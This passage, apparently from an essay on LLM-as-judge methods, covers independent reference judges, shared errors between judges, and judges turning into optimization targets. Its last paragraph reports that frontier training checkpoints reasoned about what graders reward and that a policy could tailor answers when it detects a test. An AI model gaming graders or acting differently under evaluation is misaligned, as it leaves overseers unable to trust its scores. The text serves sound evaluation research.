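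*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of how websites try to appear in AI-written search answers, gives the most complete short list of rules. It recommends using a judge from a different family than the model that writes the text, randomizing the order of the texts, and hiding from the judge which text received the treatment. It also recommends human checks on each dimension of quality, with separate figures for sensitivity (the true-positive rate) and specificity (one minus the false-positive rate), and at least one measure that involves no judge, such as whether a user clicked. A chat developer might track whether users came back with the same question, though engagement measures have their own faults.

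### Objections

The price table shows that a strong judge is affordable at checkpoints even when it is too expensive to use as the reward, which resolves most of the cost complaint that teams will raise first. These estimates don't hold for long tasks, where a judge may have to read hundreds of thousands of tokens per attempt. The reference judge doesn't have to be stronger than the training judge, as long as its errors differ. Separating the judges measures score inflation but doesn't prevent it, so a team that keeps training against a cheap judge will still get a policy that exploits it, though the team will find out sooner.

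A laboratory with the best model has no better judge available, but it can use a weaker judge that makes different errors, or a specialised one. Gehrmann tested CometKiwi, a three-year-old translation metric with 550 million parameters, on hard pairs of translations. From English into Chinese, it picked the better translation 86% of the time, against 80% for GPT-4o. From Chinese into English, it was right only 59% of the time, against 77% for GPT-4o, so a team has to test a specialised judge on its own task.

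Human experts are the other source of independent evaluation. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) covers tasks where experts can still judge outputs well, but only a small number of them. Its methods use the limited expert time for training. A laboratory that does this should reserve some expert time for the final comparison. For a leading laboratory that also wants an outside AI judge, open-weight models are the practical choice, because sending an unreleased model's answers to a competitor's judge reveals them to the competitor. But a weaker judge may miss the subtle errors that a very capable model makes.

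Judges from different companies can also share errors, so choosing judges from different developers doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent. Gehrmann had models decide whether a source article supported the claims in a summary. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 gave the same verdict 89% of the time, while the people who had labelled the data agreed with one another 73% of the time. The models he tested matched the human labels on 70% to 74% of summaries. At those rates, Gemini and GPT-5 must both have been wrong on about a fifth of the summaries, nearly three times as often as independent judges would be, though some of those errors will be bad labels, given how often the people disagreed. The best check is to measure how often the judges make the same errors on the trained policy's own outputs, using a few hundred human or known labels. Without such labels, a higher score from both judges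 could reflect either real improvement or shared errors.

The last objection is that any judge becomes an optimization target if developers consult it often enough, even if it never supplies a reward. Developers choose checkpoints and settings by its scores, publish the models that score best, and may later train on text from those models. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* goes further, arguing that a system can use anything an evaluator can. Developers can train against a panel of judges or varied prompts, which then stop working as safeguards.

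A team can slow this down by deciding in advance how many times it will consult the final judge, replacing the judge between projects, and getting new human judgments for every release. Gehrmann similarly recommends that evaluation researchers keep adopting newer and better judges, as reward-model researchers do, instead of relying on outdated defaults. Changing judges makes scores harder to compare over time, so a team should regrade the old policy's saved answers with the new judge.

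These rules don't help against a policy that works out what a grader rewards without having trained against it. OpenAI, in a post on its Alignment Blog, calls a model reward-seeking if it forms beliefs about what its grader rewards and adjusts its behaviour to match, whether the grader is a reward model in training or an evaluation grader in a test. According to the post, training checkpoints of several frontier models reasoned explicitly about what the grader would reward, without any special prompting. Such a policy could tailor its answers to an evaluation judge it has never encountered, if it can tell that it is being tested. Test prompts that look like ordinary requests make the test harder to recognise.
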